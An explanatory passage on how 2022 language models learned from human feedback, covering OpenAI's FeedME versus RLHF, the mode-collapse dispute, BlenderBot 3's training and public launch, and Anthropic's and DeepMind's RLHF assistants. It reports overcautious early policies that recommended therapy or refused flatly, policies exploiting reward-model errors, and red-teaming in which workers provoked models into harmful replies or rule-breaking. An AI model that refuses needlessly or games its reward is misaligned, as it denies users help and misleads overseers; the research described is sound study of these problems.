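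FeedME uses the marks only to decide which replies enter the training data. Suppose a labeller gives four replies marks of 7, 7, 6 and 2. FeedME trains equally on both sevens and ignores the other two replies, so the nearly perfect 6 has no more influence than the 2. A reward model could learn from five of the six possible pairs, all except the tied sevens, including that the 6 is better than the 2.

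Since InstructGPT's labellers both rated and ranked replies, one round of labelling could have supplied data for both methods. This may be what OpenAI meant when it wrote in the footnote that the API models used "the same human feedback data".

The two methods also differ in where the training replies come from. An RLHF policy learns from new replies that it generates during training, so it can discover some that are better than any the labellers saw. FeedME trains the model to write replies typical of a fixed collection, and does not reward it for improving on a reply rated 7.

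FeedME is not RLHF in the narrow sense, but reinforcement learning may still have influenced FeedME models indirectly. Asked which models had written the top-rated replies, Jan Leike said they were a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few replies from base models, if any. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 learned partly by imitating their top-rated replies.

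### The mode collapse post and its correction

The best-known mistake about these models was to attribute how repetitive text-davinci-002 could be to RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture by a researcher who writes as Janus, originally had the words "due to RLHF" in its title. "Mode collapse" is an older term for a generative model producing only a few of the many kinds of output it should, and Janus used it for a strong bias towards particular continuations.

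When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. The base model davinci gave varied replies. When Janus changed the wording partway through an answer, text-davinci-002 usually continued sensibly from the change, then returned to almost the same ending, that it is up to the individual to decide.

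A clearer test was to ask the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The davinci model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Even when the prompt described the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number.

Janus also raised the temperature, which gives less likely tokens a better chance of being chosen. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. This suggested that training had done more than raise the probability of tokens that were already likely. But the effect depended on the prompt. When the text looked like a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 chose numbers more evenly than davinci did.

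Reinforcement learning seemed a natural explanation because it rewards a policy for settling on whatever scores highest, while a base model does best in training when it leaves some probability for every plausible continuation. After the essay came out on 8 November 2022, several sources Janus considered credible said that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. Janus changed the title, added a correction and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the essay named RLHF as the cause. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected.

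The observations of text-davinci-002 still hold after the correction, but they describe a FeedME model. They are evidence that a model can become narrow without reinforcement learning in its final training, so narrow output alone does not show that a model was trained with RLHF. The comparison with davinci is less reliable, because davinci was not the base model of text-davinci-002. Janus had suspected this, and noted that code-davinci-002 usually predicted random numbers much as davinci did.

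Two examples in the essay do involve reinforcement learning, and the correction does not affect them. One is a summarization model that Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overtrained against its reward model, until it wrote every summary to the same template with the same spelling mistakes. The other is Paul Christiano's anecdote about a model that OpenAI accidentally overtrained to write positive text. Its stories ended up at a wedding party regardless of the prompt. Customers did not use either model.

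### Retests on text-davinci-003

Once text-davinci-003 was available, people could try the same prompts on an RLHF model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a Conjecture post written shortly before GPT-4's release in March 2023, found that text-davinci-003 did not share the preference for 97. The post measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003.

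The post also cast doubt on another of Janus's examples, a story in which text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave almost at once. When the base model davinci continued the same story ten times, somebody left in six of the continuations. But that test used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied.

The post suggests that the KL penalty explains the difference, because it keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. This is plausible but incomplete, because InstructGPT's penalty held the policy close to a fine-tuned model, not to the base model. If fine-tuning had already made that model's outputs less varied, the penalty would have helped keep them that way.

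The post also discusses the idea that text-davinci-002 inherited its narrowness from RLHF models whose replies it imitated. It cites the varied output of text-davinci-003 as evidence against this. That evidence is weak, because text-davinci-003 came out months later and was presumably not among the models that supplied text-davinci-002's training data.

A commenter on the post, who had spent hours writing Japanese-style verse with both models, objected that random numbers were the wrong test. In his experience, text-davinci-002 readily changed subject and form, while text-davinci-003 produced nothing but greeting-card sentiment. A model can have many options for the next word and still write the same kind of poem every time, so measuring entropy one token at a time would miss the repetition. The post's author replied that he had tried to measure the similarity of whole texts but gave up because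 the measure rated similar texts as very different.

The retest therefore refutes the claim that RLHF generally produces the collapse Janus saw in random numbers. It does not settle whether RLHF makes longer writing more uniform, which the controlled experiments described later address better. The term "mode collapse" is no longer tied to a single training method. *Generative AI mode collapse* uses it for a loss of variety after either RLHF or instruction-tuning, which is supervised training to follow instructions.

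### The dispute over OpenAI's wording

In 2025, commenters on an online forum argued about whether OpenAI had deceived people. One accused the company of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022. He challenged others to name anyone who had read the announcement correctly before the model index appeared. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. He accepted that people could easily think it was without very careful reading, and that the company had done little to correct them, although individual researchers had tried to.

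Careless reading explains only part of the mistake. A careful reader could learn from the January footnote that the API models differed from those in the paper, but not that they were trained without reinforcement learning. The phrase "slightly different" more naturally suggests changed settings than the removal of the announcement's "core technique". The footnote also predated text-davinci-002, which became available around March 2022, so readers had to guess whether it applied to that model.

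The main text was misleading because it presented the models on the API as the results of RLHF. The charge that OpenAI lied is harder to support. The company disclosed that the methods differed, its description of RLHF was true of the models in the paper, and there is no evidence that it meant to deceive anyone.

The ten-month figure is approximate. The accuser dated the index to October 2022, but in November Janus still believed that the January footnote was all OpenAI had published about the difference. The entry for text-davinci-003 almost certainly doesn't predate the model's release at the end of November.

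### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

The index seemed to offer a natural experiment, since it listed text-davinci-002 as trained by FeedME and its successor, text-davinci-003, as trained by PPO. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, including these two, on nine language-understanding tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and judging whether a review is favourable. They report that text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, but worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same. They concluded from this that RLHF makes replies more human-like but does not directly improve performance.

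In one of their tests, the models had to identify the opinion that a laptop review expressed about a particular feature. With no worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 86.4% of the time and text-davinci-003 83.8%. With three examples, text-davinci-003 was slightly ahead, at 85.9% to 85.4%. Scores on larger datasets are less comparable, because Ye and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on 1,000 items and text-davinci-003 on the whole dataset. Their findings on sentence meaning also vary with the set-up, and they list text-davinci-003 as the best model at that task when the prompt contains no examples.

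Even a precisely measured difference between the two models would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because other things may have changed too. OpenAI warned in its index that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. This is even more likely for models trained by different methods and released months apart. OpenAI may also have given text-davinci-003 extra base training.

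It is also unclear which model PPO training started from. Tech Monitor quotes OpenAI's statement that text-davinci-003 "builds on top of our previous InstructGPT models". That could mean that OpenAI continued training text-davinci-002, so that PPO came after FeedME, or only that it reused the same approach, with PPO replacing FeedME. If text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate RLHF models, it was also not a clean example of training without RLHF.

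Most of the tasks that Ye and colleagues used have a set answer, so a method could greatly improve open-ended writing without changing these scores.

Some daily users noticed a much larger improvement from davinci to text-davinci-002 than from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. This fits the idea that imitation had already taught text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, but it also had a new base model. Outsiders can no longer run a better test, because OpenAI retired the text-davinci models on 4 January 2024, according to LLM Reference, a catalogue of AI models.

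### How published studies labelled the models

Research papers contain milder forms of this confusion. In April 2022, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* tested whether models could remove particular offensive words from a sentence when told to. It called the API models the "InstructGPT counterparts" of GPT-3 and cited the RLHF paper for them. The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), describes the same experiment but calls these models "instruction-finetuned (Feedback Made Easy or FeedME)". The researchers were hardly at fault for the first label, which was OpenAI's own product name, but a reader who followed the citation would have found the wrong training method. The finding that only the largest models could use such feedback does not depend on the label.

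*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) avoids the problem by using a broader category. It compares the opinions that language models express with those of the American public, and groups the text-davinci models with others tuned on human feedback "using supervised or reinforcement learning". This label is accurate, but the group's results cannot be attributed to RLHF. Ye and colleagues label each model correctly, but then treat the change of method as the cause of the change in scores.

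Informal writing was less careful. Before the correction, one commenter wrote that text-davinci-002's unexplained confidence on a multiple-choice question was "almost certainly" due to RLHF. Others kept citing Janus's essay as evidence about RLHF after Janus had withdrawn that explanation.

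## BlenderBot 3 and learning from human feedback without reinforcement learning

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public on 5 August 2022, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It learned from human feedback by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It is easier to find out how BlenderBot 3 was trained than how OpenAI's API models were, because Meta published the code, the fine-tuning data and a logbook of the work.

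*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of the chatbot with 3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. Meta built the largest from OPT-175B, a base model the size of GPT-3 that it had already shared with researchers.

### From a message to a reply

BlenderBot 3 builds a reply in several steps, which its developers call modules. One language model performs every step except the web search itself, and a code in its input marks which step comes next. Suppose a user writes, "My cat is black. Do black cats wait longer to be adopted?" In this invented example, the steps would be:

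1. The model reads the message and outputs "do search" or "do not search". Here it should output "do search".
2. It reads the message again with its stored notes from the conversation, and outputs whether to use them. Suppose one note is "I volunteer at an animal shelter."
3. It writes a search query, such as "black cats adoption time", and the search engine Mojeek returns some documents.
4. It copies a relevant passage from the documents. Shuster and colleagues had it copy instead of summarize so that it would invent fewer facts.
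5. It picks out the note about the shelter.
6. It writes the reply, with the conversation, the passage and the note all in its input.

The model also condenses the user's message into a new note, "I have a black cat", to use later. When a message requires neither a search nor a note, the model picks a topic from the conversation, such as "cat", and bases its reply on that.

BlenderBot 3 uses a separate classifier and a list of keywords to check both the user's message and the finished reply. If either seems unsafe, it abruptly changes the subject instead of sending the reply.

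### What the released model learned from

Shuster and colleagues fine-tuned the model on roughly 4 million examples from about 20 public datasets. Some of the datasets contain questions with answers, and others conversations between crowdworkers. The researchers turned each dataset into examples for particular modules, often by a simple rule. For instance, questions from trivia collections became examples of when to search. They also mixed in about 600,000 examples of pretraining text. OpenAI had similarly mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, but here the rest of the training was supervised.

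Only one of the large datasets, FITS, consists of feedback on chatbots' replies. It supplied about 7,000 search queries, 11,000 passages from search results and 44,000 replies, which together make up less than 2% of the examples. People wrote or chose the queries and passages to correct a chatbot's mistakes. They wrote only about 11,000 better replies for the training data, so most of the 44,000 were presumably chatbot replies that people had marked as good. If so, this part of the training resembled OpenAI's FeedME.

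The released model therefore learned by supervised training on human corrections to individual modules. Shuster and colleagues describe no PPO stage. They had also developed DIRECTOR, a method for learning from good and bad ratings. They write that the released version used the module corrections "but not yet DIRECTOR".

Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), presents DIRECTOR as part of "our approach" and explains how it penalizes bad replies, but does not mention that the released model lacked it. As with OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement, readers needed a more technical document to learn which method had produced the public model.

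### The kinds of feedback in FITS

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023) created the FITS (Feedback on Interactive Talk & Search) dataset in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. They first asked 152 people what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet. From the answers they got 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau or learning about small dogs that don't trigger allergies. Paid crowdworkers then tried to complete these tasks by chatting with several bots, and gave feedback on every reply. This produced more than 14,000 conversations with over 100,000 bot replies.

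The study compared four kinds of feedback:

- **Ratings:** the crowdworker marked a reply as satisfactory or not.
- **Free text:** the crowdworker explained what was wrong.
- **Better replies:** the crowdworker wrote what the bot should have said.
- **Module corrections:** the crowdworker supplied a better search query, or selected the part of the search results that the bot should have used.

In one illustration, a user asks what is happening in F1 these days. The bot searches for "F1 metric" and replies that F1 is a metric used for classification. A rating records only that the reply was bad. A comment can add that the user meant racing, and a module correction supplies the search query "Formula 1 news". The correction identifies the failed step and gives the right output for it, which the model can imitate directly.

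After a correction, the conversation continued as if the bot had made the right choice. If the correction was a new query, for example, the bot had to use it in its next turn. Crowdworkers could therefore reach the later stages of a task even with a weak bot, which might otherwise have repeated its first mistake until they gave up.

Xu and colleagues used better replies and module corrections for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For free-text feedback, they trained the model to predict the crowdworker's comment, with special tokens marking it as feedback rather than a reply. Ratings were harder to use because a bad rating gives the model nothing to imitate.

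The researchers tried using ratings in three ways. Reranking uses a reward model to choose the best of several finished replies, without changing the chatbot. "Reward-based learning" also picks the highest-scoring replies, but then fine-tunes the chatbot to imitate them. DIRECTOR builds the judgement of good and bad into the chatbot.

### How DIRECTOR uses bad examples

A language model normally ends in a single layer, or head, that gives each possible next token a probability. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) adds a second head, a classifier that estimates, for each possible next token, the probability that the text would still be acceptable with that token added. Both heads share the rest of the network.

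The two heads train on different data. The language-model head learns from ordinary text and good replies, while the classifier head learns from text labelled good or bad. The total loss is:

L = L_LM + γ × L_class

L_LM is the usual next-token loss, L_class is the classifier's loss, and γ sets how much the classifier counts. To write a reply, DIRECTOR multiplies the outputs of the two heads:

P(x_t) = P_LM(x_t) × P_class(x_t)^γ / Z

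Here x_t is a candidate for the next token, P_LM is its probability according to the language-model head, and P_class is the classifier's probability that the token is acceptable. Dividing by Z makes the results for all candidates add up to 1. Developers can change γ after training, and setting it to zero turns the classifier off.

Suppose the language-model head gives the only two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier gives the first a 0.2 chance of being acceptable and the second 0.9. With γ at 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.36. Dividing by their sum, 0.48, gives final probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so the token that was less likely at first becomes three times as likely as the other.

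DIRECTOR can work better than reranking because it acts on every token. Reranking fails if all the finished replies are bad, whereas DIRECTOR can steer away from a bad reply while writing it. It also adds little time, since the classifier head scores all candidate tokens at once.

Arora and colleagues tested DIRECTOR on a small BlenderBot model that tended to give toxic replies to toxic messages. An independent classifier judged 61% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 75% after reranking and 90% with DIRECTOR. In ordinary conversation, all three versions matched human-written replies about equally well. When people checked replies to 150 prompts, they judged 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe, compared with 54 of the original model's.

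### What the feedback added

Xu and colleagues tested the kinds of feedback on two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Both can search the internet, but SeeKeR first writes out the relevant knowledge and then a reply, as BlenderBot 3 does. Crowdworkers chatted with each version and marked every reply. The table gives the share that they found good:

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
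|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free text | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Module corrections | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Ratings, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, with fine-tuning on top-scoring replies | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Ratings, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Module corrections and ratings, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Every kind of feedback helped. For SeeKeR, module corrections alone gave a gain of 7.4 points, compared with 9.8 for the best combination. Ratings did nearly as well when used with DIRECTOR, and are much easier to collect because each takes one click. Module corrections suit SeeKeR well because each type can train a separate step of the model. BlenderBot 2 has no step that writes out knowledge, so the researchers had to use those corrections less directly.

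In the same test, 64.8% of the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3's replies were good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, which had a prompt and worked examples for each module but no fine-tuning. The gap of almost 22 points shows the value of fine-tuning in general, but it does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Feedback was a small part of the about 4 million examples BlenderBot 3 had learned from, and Meta did not report results for a version without it. The SeeKeR comparison is a better guide to that effect because the researchers added feedback to a model they had already fine-tuned for conversation.

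Before receiving any of this feedback, SeeKeR also outperformed the prompted OPT-175B, by 49.3% to 43.0%, though OPT-175B is about 58 times its size. The smallest InstructGPT similarly outperformed the largest GPT-3, but SeeKeR needed only supervised fine-tuning, so a small tuned model outperforming a large base model is not by itself evidence for reinforcement learning.

BlenderBot 3's advantage was smaller in short conversations about general subjects. Crowdworkers gave it an average final rating of 4.45 out of 5, compared with 4.34 for SeeKeR and 4.32 for the first BlenderBot, and neither difference was statistically significant. BlenderBot 3 used knowledge in 46% of its replies, compared with 15% for the first BlenderBot, but crowdworkers more often found the older bot's individual replies engaging. BlenderBot 3's largest gains therefore came on tasks like those in FITS, which had supplied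 some of its training data.

### Filtering out malicious users

Meta planned to keep improving BlenderBot 3 with feedback from the public, who might try to teach it bad behaviour. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to learn from such a crowd. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. When all the users were honest, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it rose to 31%.

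The best filter brought it down to 12%. The filter divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. It counts how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions. If a user disagrees too often, the filter discards everything from that user. Otherwise, it removes only the labels that disagree.

Filtering each label without regard to who gave it left an error of 19%, so it helped to assume that trolls mislabel repeatedly. Removing the trolls' data with perfect knowledge of who they were still left an error of 8%, because the training set was smaller. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error from 4% to 5%.

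The filter failed against users who sent only subtly offensive messages and always marked them safe, raising the error from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues considered such users realistic and left the problem for future work.

These results come from a small safety classifier trained on 200 messages, not from a chatbot. The researchers also tried a related method on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3, and considering a person's other messages again helped to identify the bad ones. Shuster and colleagues said they would use such filters in future training, so the 31% and 12% figures do not describe the bot released to the public in August.

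### The public launch and what users flagged

Only adults in the United States could use the website. They had to agree to terms that allowed Meta to release selected conversations, but could opt out of sharing any particular one. Each reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a thumbs-down opened a list of reasons. Meta planned to retrain the bot on this feedback later, in large batches, rather than update it immediately.

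The bot soon produced offensive replies. In a note added to Meta AI's announcement on 8 August, Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, called some of them "painful to see" but defended public demonstrations as necessary for research. Meta had collected 70,000 conversations by then. Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. Those figures came from the 25% of participants who gave feedback, and covered 260,000 messages.

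Flags are a poor measure of how often a chatbot goes wrong, because users ignore most replies, good or bad. Meta later paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the conversations from August to November 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report both sets of figures:

| Problem with a reply | Flagged by users | Found by crowdworkers |
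|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Nonsensical | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Off-topic | 0.8% | 2.1% |

Crowdworkers found about eleven times as many inappropriate replies as users had flagged. They judged 17% of the bot's replies bad in some way.

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations met this definition, and in these, crowdworkers judged 23% of the human messages inappropriate but only 2.4% of the bot's. The researchers suspected that publicity had attracted people who wanted to provoke the bot, since an earlier trial with a small advertising campaign had drawn far fewer such people.

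### BlenderBot 3x and the CRINGE loss

In June 2023, Meta described BlenderBot 3x, a version trained on what the public had said to BlenderBot 3. Meta also released the data, with identifying details removed. The data contains over 353,000 conversations, 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

Training began with a reward model, as in RLHF, but this one classified single replies as good or bad instead of learning from comparisons. Xu and colleagues first trained it on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users, and it agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Filtering out unreliable users raised agreement to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements instead gave 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. Crowdworker judgements were evidently more useful per label, although the test was biased towards them because crowdworkers had also labelled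 the test data.

The reward model then labelled the bot's replies from the public conversations, since most of those replies had received no feedback. The chatbot learned from good replies by imitation and from bad ones through the CRINGE loss, short for "contrastive iterative negative generation". Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced this loss in *The CRINGE Loss*. Unlike DIRECTOR, it was designed to use bad examples without changing the model's architecture.

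Simply making each token of a bad reply less likely can have side effects, because the lost probability has to go somewhere and may go to nonsense. The CRINGE loss therefore compares each bad token with an alternative, drawn at random from the tokens that the model itself considers most likely at that point. The loss for one token is:

L_CRINGE = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

Here s_bad and s_alt are the scores the model gives the two tokens before it converts scores to probabilities. If the bad token scores 3 and the alternative scores 2, the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the scores, the loss falls to 0.31. InstructGPT's reward model uses the same loss formula, but for whole replies instead of single tokens. The total loss is the usual next-token loss for good replies plus the CRINGE loss multiplied by an adjustable weight.

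The newly trained chatbot can then write more replies, which the reward model labels, and train again on the larger collection. Xu and colleagues say that such methods don't require reinforcement learning, or can at least be seen as simple forms of it. BlenderBot 3x was closer to RLHF than BlenderBot 3 because it learned from its own new replies and a reward model's labels for them. But it did so in three large rounds of ordinary training, whereas InstructGPT's policy went through about 500 rounds of PPO.

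Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good in a sample of conversations with safe subjects. The share rose to 88.7% after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. Members of the public liked 3.47% of the new model's replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. They flagged fewer replies as off-topic or inappropriate but slightly more as nonsensical or repetitive.

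Not all of this gain came from the CRINGE loss. The researchers also improved the labelling between rounds, with extra rules to catch repetition and missing punctuation. Their experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model suggest that much of the gain came from imitation. The reward model rated 83.3% of that model's replies as good before the new training, 90.3% after imitation of good replies alone, and 90.4% when the CRINGE loss was added for bad ones. However, most of the gain in word overlap with replies written by Meta's researchers did depend on the bad examples. A second round raised the share of replies rated good to 94.5%, but the same reward model had supplied the training labels, so the ratings partly measured how well the chatbot had learned to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

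Training on good and bad replies did not make the small model safer. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggested that the reward model scored replies on too many other qualities at once, and that some replies labelled good were unsafe. They had more success teaching the small model to suggest a change of subject when a conversation became unsafe. When they trained it with one fixed sentence, it changed the subject far too often, and the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell to 39.7%. They then varied the sentence and used the CRINGE loss to discourage changes of subject in safe conversations. This gave 99.6% safe replies in the most hostile conversations and brought the share rated good back up to 90.4%.

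### The missing comparison with PPO

None of these BlenderBot studies compared its methods with full RLHF, though two of the comparisons can be mistaken for one. The "reward-based learning" that DIRECTOR beat, according to Meta's announcement, was the FITS method of fine-tuning a chatbot on its top-scoring replies, which used a reward model but not PPO.

The other comparison was with OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which Shuster and colleagues call InstructGPT. They asked both models for the latest news on 300 subjects. Evaluators found BlenderBot 3 more up to date 82% of the time and text-davinci-002 more sensible 57% of the time, with almost no difference in truthfulness. But text-davinci-002 was trained with FeedME, not RLHF. BlenderBot 3 could also search the web, and the researchers added "news july 2022" to its search queries, so the test mostly measured the benefit of web search.

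Later work at Meta did compare the CRINGE loss with PPO, on a different task. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, used AlpacaFarm, a public test of how well models follow instructions. All the methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on example replies, and used the same human comparisons. Another language model judged how often each result beat text-davinci-003:

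| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example replies only | 36.7% |
| CRINGE loss, with replies labelled good or bad | 47.7% |
| PPO | 48.5% |
| DPO | 50.2% |
| CRINGE loss, adapted to use comparisons | 54.7% |

The version of the CRINGE loss used for BlenderBot 3x came within a point of PPO, and both did far better than fine-tuning on examples alone. This suggests that most of PPO's benefit in such a test comes from the human judgements and the reward model, and that simpler training can provide it. The adapted version beat PPO, but this is less certain evidence against PPO because the researchers developed that version themselves and used a ready-made PPO model from AlpacaFarm's creators.

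AlpacaFarm tests replies to instructions, not long conversations with memory and web search, so it cannot show how BlenderBot 3 would have performed with PPO. It is also unknown whether adding PPO to training on module corrections would have helped, since these corrections specify what the model should have searched for and a score for the final reply does not. By 2023, Meta had the model, a reward model and hundreds of thousands of real conversations, which were enough for a direct test. It could have trained one copy of BlenderBot 3 with the CRINGE loss and another with PPO, then asked the same people to chat with both.

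## ChatGPT and other dialogue assistants of 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier that year, Anthropic and DeepMind had each described an assistant trained with RLHF on conversations, Anthropic in April and DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google, in September. Google had described LaMDA, a chatbot that learned from human judgements without reinforcement learning, in January. All three developers published far more detail about their systems than OpenAI did about ChatGPT, so their papers are better evidence of what RLHF does in a chatbot.

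### From single prompts to conversations

In a chatbot, the prompt is the dialogue history, up to and including the user's latest message. Suppose a user asks for a pesto recipe, gets one, and then writes, "My son can't eat nuts." A good reply changes the recipe. The policy needs the earlier messages to write that reply, and the reward model needs them to score it properly.

Labellers can also act as the user. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a worker typed a message, received two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Unlike InstructGPT's labellers, who had to guess what a stranger wanted, these workers judged replies to their own messages.

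Training still optimized one reply at a time. The reward model read the whole conversation but scored only the last reply, and the policy wrote a single reply to each history. To train it on several turns, Bai and colleagues would have needed a second model to play the user, which they left for future work. As with InstructGPT, the policy therefore received no reward for any benefit a reply had later in the conversation.

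During training, the policy added one reply to conversations that other models had produced, whereas in tests, workers held new conversations with the policies themselves. The reward model predicted much larger improvements than the workers' choices showed, and this difference in conversations explained a significant part of the gap.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Anthropic's assistant came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues started from a model trained to behave as if Anthropic's prompt of example conversations were always there. They then trained a reward model and used PPO, without first fine-tuning the assistant on replies written by labellers.

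About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers selected workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement with the researchers, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% in OpenAI's work on summaries.

The workers made two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

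Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted sharply. A reward model trained on data for only one of them did much worse than chance on the other, because a model that has seen only helpfulness data, for example, will tend to score a clear plan for a robbery above a refusal. Training on both sets solved much of the problem, especially in large models. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest.

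Some early policies were far too cautious, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their own instructions, under which workers always picked the more harmful reply. These conversations therefore grew more harmful, and the data contained few examples of a harmful request handled well. A flat refusal scored highly and was easy to learn. The researchers would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, a skill they called "hostage negotiation".

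They partly remedied this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also advised other developers to ask workers for the better reply, even in hostile conversations. Policies trained only for helpfulness were rated more helpful but were much easier to provoke into harmful replies. Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), started from such a model and used AI feedback to make it harmless.

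### Fresh comparisons and larger models

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's scores rise. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The two models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were less prone to this.

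The researchers responded by collecting comparisons of replies from their best policies, then training new reward models and policies on the enlarged dataset. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks and gained 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons. Raters' choices became harder to predict as the replies improved. The final reward model predicted the preferred reply in 74% of comparisons from the initial assistant but only 67% of those from the newest policies.

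Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the fresh data, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers ran a fairer test with two helpfulness datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the initial assistant, and the other drew equally on three stages of the project. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain did not come merely from having more data. But the workers had probably improved over the same period, which could explain part of the gain.

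Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy had changed. This divergence is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's KL penalty. Doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. They speculated, but did not test, that while this pattern holds, reinforcement learning mainly concentrates the model on things it could already do, and that new skills might show up as a departure from the pattern.

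Bai and colleagues averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. With no worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for small models but raised it for those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the large models did about as well as before RLHF. Results on computer code followed the same trend with model size, although a plain prompt improved the largest code model slightly more than RLHF did.

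Anthropic's researchers concluded that the training caused essentially no loss of performance in large models, which seems to contradict OpenAI's results. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored lower on several tests after PPO, including HellaSwag, one of the seven that Anthropic used. The two sets of results are hard to compare because Anthropic listed the answer options in its multiple-choice questions, a format that favoured large models, and because OpenAI's largest drops were on tests that Anthropic did not run.

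The workers' judgement set a limit on quality. They often preferred replies with web links that did not work, although Bai and colleagues had instructed them that lying isn't helpful. They also preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired writers 56% of the time, but the researchers considered many of the writers' prompts too easy. In a harder conversation, the assistant said that five is greater than seven. When challenged, it gave a muddled explanation and ended by calling five the smaller number.

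These experiments show that RLHF improved on a model that behaved as if it had a good prompt. They do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the human judgements, because Bai and colleagues did not train a version to imitate the replies that workers preferred.

### Sparrow's rules and search results

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions with the help of Google Search. DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it with advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than PPO.

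DeepMind gave Sparrow 23 rules, including bans on making threats, offering financial advice and claiming to have feelings. Paid raters read unfinished conversations and chose the best of several continuations for each. In a separate task, they each received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether they had succeeded.

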